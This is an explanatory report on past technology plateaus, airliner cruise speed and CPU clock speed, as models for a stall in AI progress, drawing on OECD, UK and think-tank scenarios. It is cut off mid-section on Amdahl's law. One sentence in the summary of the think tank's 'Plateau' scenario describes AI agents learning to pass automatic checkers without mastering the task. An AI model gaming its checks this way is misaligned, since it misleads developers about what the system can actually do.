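# Past Technology Plateaus as Models for a Stall in AI Progress

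## What a technology plateau is and how AI scenarios use past ones

A technology plateau is a period of years in which the best result on a chosen measure barely improves. Airliners, for example, got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and have cruised at about the same speed since. People who forecast AI progress have begun to use past plateaus as models because deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, has not yet had a long one.

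The clearest use of past technologies in AI scenarios is in a working paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) describes four futures and pairs each with a past technology. It also gives each future a rough time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, here 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

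| Future to 2030 | Past technology | What happened to it | Assumed path of the AI time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Passenger aircraft speed | Rose fast from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off near 500 knots | Levels off at twice the 2025 value |
| Progress slows | Antibiotic discovery | A rush of new drugs from the 1940s to the 1960s, then fewer | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last |
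| Progress continues | Moore's law | Chips doubled in computing power about every two years for five decades | Doubles at the current rate |
| Progress accelerates | DNA sequencing | Cost efficiency improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last |

The four futures are based on a literature review, interviews with nine specialists in computing and robotics (including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell), and standard government foresight methods such as trend analysis and technology road-mapping. An OECD expert group then commented on the drafts. Each future is scored on nine OECD indicators of AI capability, from language to robotic intelligence, on a scale where 5 means human level. In the stalled future, all nine scores stay where they were in late 2024, at 2 or 3.

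The paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios because its authors think the uncertainty is too great. Its evidence on capabilities stops in October 2025. The specialists' own expectations for 2030 ranged from "slows" to "continues", though some also found a halt plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, also presents four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD. It also found little agreement among experts about which path is most likely.

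### How much work the analogue does

The aircraft case contributes very little to the scenario of stalled AI progress. It takes up two sentences, and deleting them would not change any score, task length or cause in that scenario. One sentence describes how aircraft speeds rose and then levelled off. The other explains that drag climbs so steeply near the sound barrier that faster flight made no sense for passenger travel. Hobbs and colleagues do not say how long the plateau lasted, whether anything ended it, or what aircraft makers improved in the meantime.

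The analogue also covers only part of the scenario. In the paper, AI progress could stall because bigger models stop yielding better ones, developers run out of computing power or data, investors leave, the public turns wary, or governments halt development on purpose or by accident. Aircraft speed illustrates a technical limit that makes further gains too expensive, but not a stall that begins when investors leave. The natural comparison for that is an AI winter, a period of sharply reduced funding for AI research and interest in it. The paper mentions past "winters" in one line, which refers to an annex on computing power, data and algorithms that does not discuss them.

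The four cases also measure different things. Aircraft speed is a performance figure, antibiotic discovery is a count of new drugs, Moore's law here means computing power, and the sequencing case is about cost. When antibiotic discovery slows, doctors still have a growing stock of known antibiotics, but when cruising speed levels off, passengers travel no faster than before. The four curves are therefore not directly comparable, and none of them measures anything close to the general capability that the AI scenarios describe. The scenarios are presented as aids to discussion, not predictions. These differences need not matter to a policymaker who only wants an illustration, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to know how long a stall in AI might last.

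### Two other slow worlds

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) describes five futures that civil servants can use to test their policies. The Office scored six uncertainties, including capability, adoption and labour displacement, from 1 to 5 and combined the scores into storylines. It does not say how likely each future is.

Of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, "Slow Burn" has the lowest capability score. Progress slows after 2028 because computing power runs short, current designs reach their limits, and developers lack good data for many specialised kinds of work. A market correction in the same year puts many start-ups out of business. AI systems still write nearly all code by 2030 and outperform experts in cybersecurity, but they struggle with open-ended work and with retaining skills they learn after release. The office says that even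 a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026. "Slow Burn" is therefore a slowdown, meaning continued improvement at a lower rate, and none of the British scenarios contains a plateau.

The Office cites a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for February 2026, already well above what the OECD allows for its stalled systems in 2030.

*The future of AI*, a report by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes a scenario called "Plateau" that runs from mid-2025 to 2029. Developers use up the high-quality text on the internet, and artificial data prove an expensive and poor substitute. They train agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf) against automatic checkers, but the agents learn to pass the checks without mastering the task. A trade war and a poor economic outlook scare off investors. By late 2026 capabilities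 have levelled off, although engineers keep shrinking the models until good ones run on phones.

Then an invented company, FrontierAI, gambles on a last training run with five times the computing power of any earlier public model, and the story splits into two endings. In "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains, AI shares crash, and people spend the following years putting existing AI to good use. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run works, and the plateau ends within about a year. The storyline starts from mid-2025, so its dates deserve little weight by now. The split deserves more, because FrontierAI's managers, deciding in early 2027, have no way to tell whether progress has reached a limit or only paused.

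Neither document relies on a past case. The Government Office for Science makes one brief comparison, saying that AI's economic legacy could stay as modest as that of information and communication technology in the 1990s if obstacles to adoption persist. This comparison is about use and economic growth rather than a technical plateau, because computers were improving very quickly then. CFG has a fictional chief executive muse about a new "AI winter" and compares the recovery of 2028 with the aftermath of the dot-com bust, but gives no dates or figures for either.

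### Three things called a stall

Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "stall" for three different events.

A **performance plateau** is the case defined at the start: the best achieved value stops rising. Airliner speed is the standard example.

An **adoption stall** occurs when people stop building or using a technology, whether or not its performance could still improve. For example, American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors in the late 1970s, although engineers kept designing better ones.

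A **forecast slip** is the repeated postponement of a predicted date. Fusion researchers have repeatedly pushed back the date they predict for the first power plant, though over the same decades their experimental machines got much closer to the conditions a plant would need.

These events can occur separately, as the AI scenarios show. In the OECD's stalled future, capabilities freeze while firms keep adopting existing systems. The British scenarios "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" share the same low score on capability, but adoption scores 1 in the first and 3 in the second, because cheap models that anyone can download and adapt let businesses fit AI to their needs. Some of the specialists whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted expect fairly slow progress to 2030 and broadly human-level systems in later decades. If they are right, anyone who forecast such systems for 2030 will have to move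 the date, even if no measure of AI performance has gone flat.

Evidence for one kind of stall is therefore weak evidence for another. A missed deadline or a cancelled data centre does not show that performance has hit a ceiling.

### The S-curve

The usual mathematical picture of a plateau is the S-curve: growth starts slowly, speeds up, then flattens towards a ceiling. The simplest version is the logistic function:

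P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here P(t) is the value of the measure at time t. L is the ceiling, which P approaches but never reaches. The midpoint t₀ is the time when P equals half of L and its absolute growth is fastest. The constant k sets how steep the curve is.

With a ceiling of 100 and k = 0.2 per year, for example, the measure grows by about 22% a year long before the midpoint, and the growth looks exponential. At the midpoint it stands at 50 and gains 5 points a year. It reaches 88 ten years later and 98 after twenty, then gains less than two points in the following decade. The same rule produces both the boom and the plateau, because growth depends on both how much has been achieved and how much room is left.

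Forecasters can learn little about L from the early part of the curve. Suppose a second curve has the same k, a ceiling ten times as high and a midpoint eleven and a half years later. Ten years before the first curve's midpoint, the two curves are at 12 and 13, a difference too small to detect in noisy data. At the first curve's midpoint, they are at 50 and 91. By the time forecasters can tell the two ceilings apart, the first technology is already halfway to its ceiling.

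A logistic curve also cannot represent a restart, the return of sustained improvement after a plateau. A restart needs a second curve with a higher ceiling, usually made possible by a different method. The OECD's sequencing case fits this pattern. Hobbs and colleagues attribute the speed of progress to new sequencing methods rather than improvements to a single method.

A fall in growth rates does not by itself show that a ceiling lies ahead. In the OECD's "slows" future, each doubling of the time horizon takes 30% longer than the one before. Growth is then no longer exponential but roughly proportional to time raised to the power 2.6. This is far slower in the long run, but the time horizon would still eventually pass any given level.

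### Why a plateau belongs to a measure

P(t) has to be the value of something, and the choice of that something can create a plateau or hide one.

Some measures have a maximum, such as 100% on a test. AI systems have reached the top of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks picked because earlier language models did badly on them, so their scores on it can't rise any further, even if the systems keep improving.

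Two measures can also show different amounts of progress between the same two systems. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, users of LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers, did not prefer it to the older GPT-4o. A forecaster with only that ranking would have seen no progress. But Hobbs and colleagues report that accuracy on questions from an American high-school mathematics competition rose from 42% for GPT-4o to 99.6% for GPT-5. Some of the experts they consulted suggested that most users would not notice this improvement because they do not ask chatbots about competition mathematics or hard programming. Tone also mattered, since many users missed the older model's warmer manner.

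A coarse scale can hide progress. In the OECD's stall scenario, AI systems double their time horizon from the 2025 level, yet all nine capability indicators show roughly zero change because a five-step scale is too coarse to register the improvement. In a variant of this scenario, AI systems get markedly better at mathematics and programming while their other capabilities stay the same. The OECD still classes this as a stall, though a software company probably would not.

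Developers also respond to a plateau by working on something else. In CFG's storyline, when frontier capability stops improving, engineers turn to making models smaller and cheaper, which leads to models that fit on a phone. AI could then be stalled by one measure and improving quickly by another in the same year.

Forecasters need five facts about a past plateau before it is of much use to them. The first is which measure stalled, and whether it concerned performance, adoption or only a promised date. The second is why it stalled, because physical limits, rising costs and a loss of investors call for different remedies. The third is how long the plateau lasted. This fact is most often missing, and CFG's two endings depend on it. The fourth is what improved instead, since users may have cared more about that than about the stalled measure. The fifth is what ended the plateau, if anything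 did. The Government Office for Science warns that institutions used to slow AI progress could be caught off guard if a new kind of model suddenly brought a breakthrough, and a government planning for that would want to know how much notice people had in earlier cases.

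## Passenger aircraft speed: when going faster costs too much

Airliners became about six times faster between the mid-1920s and the late 1950s, before their speed levelled off.

*Is Supersonic Just A Loser?*, an article from about 2015 on the aviation news site AVweb, describes how airliner cruise speeds rose. They doubled between the Ford Tri-Motor and the Douglas DC-3, almost doubled again with the big piston airliners that followed the Second World War, and rose by nearly half with the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. The article gives speeds in miles per hour only from the Comet onwards, so the first three speeds below are estimates from its ratios.

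| Aircraft | In service from | Cruise speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Tri-Motor | 1926 | about 90 mph |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | about 175 mph |
| Large piston airliners | late 1940s | about 335 mph |
| de Havilland Comet | 1952 | 500 mph |
| Concorde | 1976 (retired 2003) | 1,320 mph |
| Fastest airliners today | – | 570 mph |

The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, already flew at roughly the speed of a modern airliner. *Supersonic Flight*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) web page, puts today's airliners at 550 to 600 mph. The OECD's ceiling of 500 knots (575 mph) is within that range.

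The speed of ordinary airliners therefore levelled off around 1960, about sixteen years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers. A forecaster who tracked only the fastest airliner in service would see a jump in 1976 and a fall in 2003, even though the speed of the typical airliner stayed flat throughout, because only 14 Concordes entered service.

Airliner speeds had doubled about every ten years up to the Comet. If that had continued from 1960, airliners would now fly at more than 40,000 mph, well above the speed a rocket needs to escape the Earth. Speed had to level off eventually, but in the 1950s few people expected it to happen so soon. Military jets had already flown faster than sound, and many engineers thought supersonic airliners could be in service in the 1960s.

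### Why speed became expensive

Engineers express high speeds as a Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. Mach 1 is about 760 mph at sea level but only about 660 mph in the cold air at 55,000 feet. The fastest ordinary airliners cruise at Mach 0.85.

At low speeds, the air ahead of an aircraft starts moving aside before the aircraft arrives, because pressure waves travel ahead of it at the speed of sound. Near Mach 1, the aircraft almost keeps pace with those waves. Air also speeds up as it flows over the curved top of a wing, so some of the air exceeds the speed of sound while the aircraft is still flying below that speed. These pockets of fast air end in shock waves, which are abrupt jumps in pressure. Creating shock waves takes energy, so they add resistance, called wave drag, that the engines have to overcome.

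Wave drag is small up to a certain speed and then rises steeply, and modern airliners cruise just below that speed. The drag penalty is worst around Mach 1 and eases somewhat at higher speeds, though the ratio of drag to lift stays much higher than at subsonic speeds. Cruise speeds therefore did not rise gradually from 570 to 600 to 650 mph. Airlines could stay below the speed where drag rises steeply or buy a completely different aircraft that flew far above it.

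The usual measure of this penalty is the lift-to-drag ratio. In level flight, lift equals the aircraft's weight and thrust equals drag, so an aircraft with a ratio of 17 needs one pound of thrust for every 17 pounds of weight, and an aircraft with a ratio of 7 needs one pound for every 7.

The Breguet range equation turns that ratio into distance:

R = (V / c) × (L / D) × ln(W₁ / W₂)

R is the distance the aircraft can cruise, V is its speed, and c is its specific fuel consumption, the pounds of fuel an engine burns per hour for each pound of thrust. L is lift and D is drag. W₁ and W₂ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise, and the difference is the fuel burned. The equation includes the natural logarithm, ln, because an aircraft needs less thrust as it burns fuel and gets lighter.

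Speed helps in this equation, because an aircraft that flies twice as fast burns fuel for half as long on the same route. Any fuel penalty for speed has to come from a worse lift-to-drag ratio or engines that burn fuel faster, and Concorde had both.

### Concorde against a Boeing 747

The table shows the equation's results for a 3,500-mile flight, about the distance from London to New York, assuming cruise conditions throughout. The lift-to-drag ratios and fuel consumption are rounded values of the kind engineers use for first estimates.

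| | Concorde | Early Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, V | 1,320 mph | 570 mph |
| Fuel consumption, c | 1.2 per hour | 0.6 per hour |
| Lift-to-drag ratio, L/D | 7 | 17 |
| (V / c) × (L / D) | 7,700 miles | about 16,000 miles |
| Fuel burned, as share of starting weight | 37% | 20% |
| Passengers and cargo, as share of take-off weight | 6% | 20% |
| Fuel per pound of passengers and cargo | about 6 lb | about 1 lb |

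Concorde's engines burned twice as much fuel per pound of thrust, but its speed more than made up for that, so its disadvantage in range came entirely from its lower lift-to-drag ratio. The sixfold gap in the last row fits the general estimate that supersonic travel takes five to seven times as much fuel as subsonic travel. The real gap was probably somewhat wider, since Concorde also had to climb, accelerate and wait to land at speeds that didn't suit its shape.

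Concorde's small payload left almost no margin for error. On these figures, a lift-to-drag ratio 5% worse than planned would have cut its payload by about a quarter, because the extra fuel would have displaced passengers. The same shortfall would have cut the 747's payload by about a twentieth. With 2% less range, Concorde could not have crossed the Atlantic.

Concorde had about 100 seats, roughly a quarter as many as a 747, and cost about twice as much to operate. Each seat was therefore around eight times as expensive to fly.

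Engineers could not design the problem away, because an aircraft that flies well at supersonic speed tends to fly badly at subsonic speed, and vice versa. A thin body with narrow swept wings works best above Mach 1 but gives little lift at take-off. *The Future of Aviation* (Lesiv and Maini, 2023), written for the investment firm Contrary, explains that the wide fans that make modern jet engines economical would also create far too much drag at supersonic speed. Concorde instead used narrow turbojets, which were loud and burned a lot of fuel.

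### How economics and law entered

A supersonic airliner was still possible, and governments were willing to pay for one. In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde under a treaty with no exit clause. By 1973 spending had reached about five times the first estimate. Britain came to regret the project, but France wanted it for prestige and industrial development and refused to cancel.

The United States started its own programme in 1963 and chose Boeing's design, the 2707, in 1966. It was to carry up to 300 passengers at up to Mach 3. The design became much less economical as it grew heavier. By the end of the decade, Boeing expected it to weigh 100,000 pounds more than a 747, carry two-thirds as many people and cost twice as much to buy. The company, which had paid for the 747 itself, told the government it no longer planned to put the supersonic aircraft into production. Congress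 ended the funding in 1971, after the programme had spent more than $800 million without completing an aircraft.

The 1973 oil crisis further hurt Concorde's prospects by raising fuel prices before it entered service, while the 747 was making subsonic Atlantic crossings cheaper. Almost every airline cancelled its orders, and only the state-owned carriers of Britain and France took the aircraft, at a steep discount. The FAA had once predicted sales of up to 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, which AVweb calls "delusional" in hindsight.

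Concorde lost money for both British Airways and Air France nearly every year in its first five years of service. British Airways flew each aircraft for an average of 2.6 hours a day, instead of the planned 7.5. It later made an operating profit by raising fares and dropping every regular route except London to New York. That profit excludes the cost of developing and buying the aircraft.

The legal obstacle came from the sonic boom. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a cone of shock waves behind it, and people along its whole supersonic route hear a bang when the cone passes over them. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* describes how the FAA exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for six months in 1964, partly to learn whether residents would get used to them. The share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to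 73%, and the share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37% to 56%. The agency received more than 5,000 damage claims.

In 1973 the FAA banned civil flights above Mach 1 over US land, except with special permission. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the ban was meant to protect people from sonic booms, and it covered every supersonic flight because researchers could not yet identify an acceptable level of boom.

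### Physics, cost or the ban?

The OECD attributes the plateau to drag. Concorde still carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, but drag made each seat so expensive that only a few wealthy travellers and two governments would pay. The OECD's account explains why cheap flight stops near Mach 0.85, but not why a faster, more expensive service failed to survive alongside it, the way first class survives alongside economy. Fuel prices, small production runs and noise are needed to explain that.

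The shock waves that cause wave drag also reach the ground as sonic booms, so the same effect that made supersonic flight more expensive also led to public opposition and legal restrictions.

Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* gives much more weight to the ban on supersonic flight over land. Boom is developing a supersonic airliner and would benefit if the ban were lifted. It argues that supersonic travel should have begun with small business jets, whose buyers pay well to save time. About 75% of business jet miles are over land, so the ban removed most of the benefit. Boom also suspects that the real aim was to protect American manufacturers from Concorde, because a rule about noise would have limited noise rather than speed. The FAA's stated reason, that nobody knew where to set a noise limit, is at least plausible.

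The argument about business jets is a good one, but the ban is a weaker explanation for large airliners because Congress dropped the American aircraft two years before the ban. Boeing and the airlines could see a ban coming, which may have hurt the project, but the aircraft was already too heavy and too expensive to run. Concorde also lost money on ocean routes, where the ban did not apply. In the 1990s NASA and several manufacturers studied a 300-seat supersonic airliner for flights over water only. They could not match the costs of ordinary aircraft or meet the airport noise limits they expected, and NASA ended the work in 1999.

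The Soviet Union offers a partial test, because it had enormous distances to cover over land and put its own supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, into service. Aeroflot, the national airline, withdrew the plane, and its director of operations later said it had become too expensive to run. The Tu-144 was a worse aircraft than Concorde, with a shorter range and a cabin so loud that passengers passed notes, so its failure is weak evidence about how a better design might have done.

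Boom concedes that Concorde was uneconomical, and claims there is a market for more than 1,000 of its own aircraft even with the ban in place. If that is true, the ban cannot explain why there are no supersonic airliners. The ban probably closed off a gradual route to supersonic airliners through business jets, but high costs would probably have kept large ones rare even without it.

### What improved instead

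Once speeds stopped rising, manufacturers worked on reducing fuel burn instead. Lesiv and Maini, using data from the International Council on Clean Transportation, report that the average fuel burn of new commercial jets has fallen by 50% since 1960. That is a decline of roughly 1% a year, whereas speed had been growing by nearly 7% a year.

The shift also helped prolong the speed plateau, because each improvement to subsonic aircraft raised the standard that a supersonic one had to meet. Passengers and cargo now make up about 24% of a modern jetliner's weight, compared with 20% for the 747 and 6% for Concorde.

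Safety also improved greatly. Three crashes forced the first Comets out of service within a few years. Lesiv and Maini put the chance of an airline accident today at about one in a million.

The evidence on fares is weaker. AVweb's author paid $199 for a return flight from New York to Europe in 1971, about $1,168 in 2014 money and slightly less than a typical fare when he wrote. He had a discounted youth ticket, so the comparison is poor evidence about average fares, but it does not show that they fell. Airlines do not automatically pass fuel savings on to passengers.

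### The attempted restart

Several companies have tried to bring back supersonic passenger flight. AVweb reported that Aerion was promising to deliver a supersonic business jet by 2020, but the company closed in 2021. No passenger aircraft has flown faster than sound since Concorde retired.

The legal obstacle is now weakening. President Trump's executive order of 6 June 2025, Federal Register's *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (2025), gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the overland ban and two years to issue final noise standards. The FAA missed the first deadline and published a proposal only on 2 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The ban was still in force in late November 2026. The agency also has to set noise limits for take-off and landing, and it aims to finish both rules by mid-2027. In March 2026,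 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the FAA to allow supersonic flights whose booms do not reach the ground. The bill was waiting for the Senate in July, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

The proposed rule would let an aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if its sonic boom raised the pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Popular Science's figure for Concorde works out to about 2 pounds per square foot, about 18 times the limit.

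One way to comply is a technique called Mach cutoff, which Boom's small test aircraft, the XB-1, demonstrated in February 2025, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air above, so shock waves bend upwards on their way down. If the aircraft is only slightly supersonic, they turn back before they reach the ground. For this to work in still air, the aircraft must fly slower than sound travels at ground level. That limit is about 760 mph, only a third faster than today's airliners.

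NASA is testing another approach with the X-59, a research aircraft whose very long nose spreads out its shock waves so that people on the ground should hear a soft thump. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026 (Bartels, *NASA’s new supersonic plane notches key milestone*, 2026). A week later it reached its planned cruising speed of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, and in September it reached Mach 1.53 (El Cronista, *NASA’s experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound*, 2026).

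Those flights show that the aircraft works, but not yet that it is quiet. A conventional aircraft followed the X-59 on its first 25 flights to monitor it, and dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight* notes that the conventional aircraft's sonic booms drowned out any thump. As of late October, NASA had not yet taken the sound measurements. After that, it plans to fly over towns and ask residents what they think. Popular Science criticises the FAA for proposing to lift the ban before anyone has run such tests with the new technology.

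Boom's main obstacle is now the aircraft itself. Its planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7, or about 1,100 mph. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and the other large engine makers declined to join, so Boom decided to build its own engine. Boom first ran the core of a prototype on 21 November 2026, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026), and expects to test a complete engine around mid-2027.

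Boom plans to help pay for the airliner by first selling a version of the engine as a power generator for AI data centres. Its first announced customer, Crusoe, had ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion, but the deal collapsed in September 2026. Boom says it has other buyers, but it has not named them.

The airliner is also late. Boom's official target for Overture was 2029, but its chief executive, Blake Scholl, said in October 2026 that it "might be a year or two later than we hoped." Even if Boom succeeds, Overture will be slower than Concorde was in 1976, and passengers will pay business-class fares. A small, expensive fleet would again fly faster than the plateau, while most passengers continued to fly at the speed of a 707.

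## CPU clock speed: when heat stops one measure and progress moves to another

A central processing unit (CPU), the chip that runs a computer's programs, works in time with a clock. At each tick, some of its transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches, turn on or off, and the chip completes another small step. Clock speed is the number of ticks per second, measured in megahertz (MHz), or millions, and gigahertz (GHz), or billions.

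Intel's processors went from 5 MHz in 1979 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, according to Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. Their clock speed grew by about 30% a year. Had that rate continued, PCs would now run at more than 1,000 GHz. As of June 2026, the fastest PC processor was Intel's Core i9-14900KS. Its top speed is 6.2 GHz, according to PC Gamer's *New rumour claims with '100%' confidence that AMD's next-gen Zen 6 desktop*. It can run at that speed only in short bursts.

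Moore's law describes a different measure, the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that this number was doubling at a regular pace, and in 1975 he put the pace at one doubling every two years. Manufacturers have stayed close to that pace despite several mistaken announcements of its end, though doing so has taken a growing research effort. They have done it mainly by raising transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre.

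| Year | Processor | Top clock speed | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 0.74 MHz | 2,300 |
| 1979 | Intel 8088 | 5 MHz | 29,000 |
| 2005 | Intel Pentium 4 (late version) | 3.8 GHz | 169 million |
| 2017 | AMD Epyc | 3.2 GHz | 19 billion |
| 2020 | Nvidia A100 (graphics processor) | 1.4 GHz | 54 billion |
| 2024 | Intel Core i9-14900KS | 6.2 GHz | not published |

The A100 has about 320 times as many transistors as the Pentium 4 and is about six times as large, so density rose roughly fiftyfold in fifteen years. Over the same period, the top clock speed of a PC processor rose by only about 40%, from 3.8 to 5.3 GHz. *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* (Jani, 2021) gives the transistor counts for the 4004 and the A100, and Intel lists the count for the Pentium 4.

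The OECD's scenarios equate Moore's law with growth in computing power. The difference between the two hardly mattered before 2004, because each new generation of chips had more transistors and also ran faster.

### Why shrinking once made chips faster for free

A chip turns electricity into heat whenever its transistors switch. Engineers estimate this dynamic power as:

P = aCV²f

P is the power in watts, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency. C is the chip's capacitance, the charge its wires and transistors hold per volt. The activity factor a is the share of that capacitance the chip charges in an average clock tick, which is small because most of the circuits are idle at any moment. Voltage is squared because a higher voltage puts more charge on each wire and each unit of charge then requires more energy.

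In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his co-workers worked out how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter, by reducing the voltage in step with the transistor's dimensions (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*). Engineers call this rule Dennard scaling. The first column of figures below shows its effect over one generation of chips, with each value as a multiple of the generation before.

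| | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed | Voltage falls a little, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and width of a transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Power per unit of area** | **1** | **2** | **1** |

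Under Dennard scaling, power per transistor changes by 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about 0.5. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so that area gives off as much heat as before. The new chip runs faster and does more work without needing better cooling.

If the voltage stays fixed, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1² × 1.4, or about 1, so each transistor uses as much power as the larger one it replaced. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so power per unit of area doubles. After three such generations, a square millimetre of chip would give off eight times as much heat.

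The last column is close to what manufacturers have done since the mid-2000s. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* uses similar arithmetic to show that if the energy per switch only halves, doubling the number of transistors uses up the whole saving, so the clock speed has to stay the same. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have run for decades without Dennard scaling, because the chips would have melted. That is right for chips whose clocks keep getting faster, but designers could keep adding transistors once they gave up on faster clocks.

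### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor is an imperfect switch. The chip turns it off by raising an energy barrier to block electrons, but the electrons' energies vary, and a few always have enough to cross. This flow, called leakage current, heats the chip even when nothing is switching.

The height of the barrier is the transistor's threshold voltage. Each cut of 0.1 volts in the threshold raises leakage about tenfold, according to *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), an expert review by the US National Research Council. When thresholds were around 0.8 volts, leakage was too small to matter. Four generations of Dennard scaling would lower the threshold to about 0.19 volts and multiply each transistor's leakage about a million times. Leakage had begun to affect total chip power by the time of the 90-nanometre manufacturing process, which Intel introduced in 2004.

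The tenfold rule comes from temperature. The spread of the electrons' energies corresponds to a voltage of kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge on an electron. At room temperature this is about 26 millivolts, however small the transistor. Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, summarized the difficulty on a slide as "kT/q does not scale" (*Scaling, Power and the Future of CMOS*).

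Manufacturers could not avoid this by keeping the threshold high and lowering only the supply voltage, because a transistor's speed depends on the difference between the two. According to an estimate in a National Research Council slide deck, a good switch needs a threshold of at least 200 to 300 millivolts and a supply voltage at least three times as high. The minimum supply voltage is therefore between 0.6 and 0.9 volts. Refrigerating the chip would reduce leakage, but the refrigeration usually uses more power than it saves.

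Leakage was one cause of the stall, and diminishing returns from shorter clock ticks were another. Clock speeds had been rising by about 30% a year, while Dennard scaling accounts for perhaps 15 to 18% a year. Designers got the rest by splitting each instruction into more and shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each tick. In the late 1980s one tick lasted as long as 60 to 90 basic switching operations. By 2003–2004 it lasted only 12 to 25, and shortening it further brought little extra performance.

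This method also used a lot of power. The National Research Council compared the Pentium 4 with the i486, an Intel chip from 1989, after removing the effect of better manufacturing. The newer design was about six times as fast and used 23 times as much power. By then the hottest processors used close to 130 watts, which the council considered the limit for air cooling. So even if leakage had not become a problem, clock speed would probably have grown at only about half its earlier rate.

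### What Intel did in 2004

On 7 May 2004 Intel dropped two processors it was developing, code-named Tejas and Jayhawk, to concentrate on dual-core chips (Semiconductor Digest, 2004). A dual-core chip has two complete processors, called cores. Intel brought its dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*.

Intel's explanations did not quite agree. IT World Canada reported that a spokesman denied engineering difficulties were behind the decision and said dual-core chips made more business sense. But the New York Times, quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004), wrote that the company had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". The two accounts are compatible if faster clocks made poor business sense because of heat.

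In October Intel also cancelled a 4 GHz version of the Pentium 4, leaving 3.8 GHz as its top speed. The Financial Times called this the end of a 30-year strategy (London, 2004, *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips*). The Register (2004) wrote that Intel would probably pass 4 GHz in 2006, but Intel's first processor with a standard speed of 4 GHz didn't go on sale until 2014.

The clock speed plateau has lasted about 22 years so far. Enthusiasts have pushed an Intel chip to 9.2 GHz with extreme cooling, still short of the 10 GHz Intel once promised (PC Gamer's *Overclockers squeeze a record topping 9.2 GHz out of a 14900KF*). TweakTown's *AMD Zen 6 will target a 7 GHz boost clock* predicts new desktop chips from AMD and Intel in 2027, but the 7 GHz figure is a rumour. Even if true, it would be less than twice the speed of 2004 chips.

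Manufacturers had solved an earlier heat problem by changing the type of circuit they used. In the early 1980s most chips used circuits that drew power all the time, and the chips were getting too hot. The industry moved to CMOS, which uses little power except when it switches, and cut the energy per operation more than tenfold. CMOS already existed when manufacturers needed it, but in 2004 they had no comparable replacement for it. A study that the National Research Council cites put the gain from exotic new transistor materials at about twofold at best, because those transistors also work by raising and lowering an energy barrier. The council expected any really different device to take at least ten years to reach mass production.

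### Several slower cores instead of one fast one

The power figures for Intel's older designs also show why two cores were attractive. From the i486 to the Pentium 4, power consumption rose roughly in proportion to performance^1.73. By that relationship, a core two-thirds as fast needs only half the power, so two of them can do a third more work than one fast core for the same power. Four cores, each 45% as fast as the original, can do 80% more.

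Researchers had been proposing such chips since the mid-1990s, but the proposals attracted little interest while single processors were still getting more than 50% faster every year.

Graphics processors go much further in trading clock speed for more cores. To draw an image, a computer has to calculate the colours of millions of pixels, and it can calculate most of them independently. A graphics processor therefore has many small, slow cores. Nvidia's A100 has about 6,900, which run at less than half the clock speed of a Pentium 4. Graphics processors later helped revive neural networks, whose calculations can be divided in a similar way.

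### What more cores cannot speed up

Extra cores only help with work that a programmer can divide among them. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, set out the consequence in 1967, and the usual form of Amdahl's law is:

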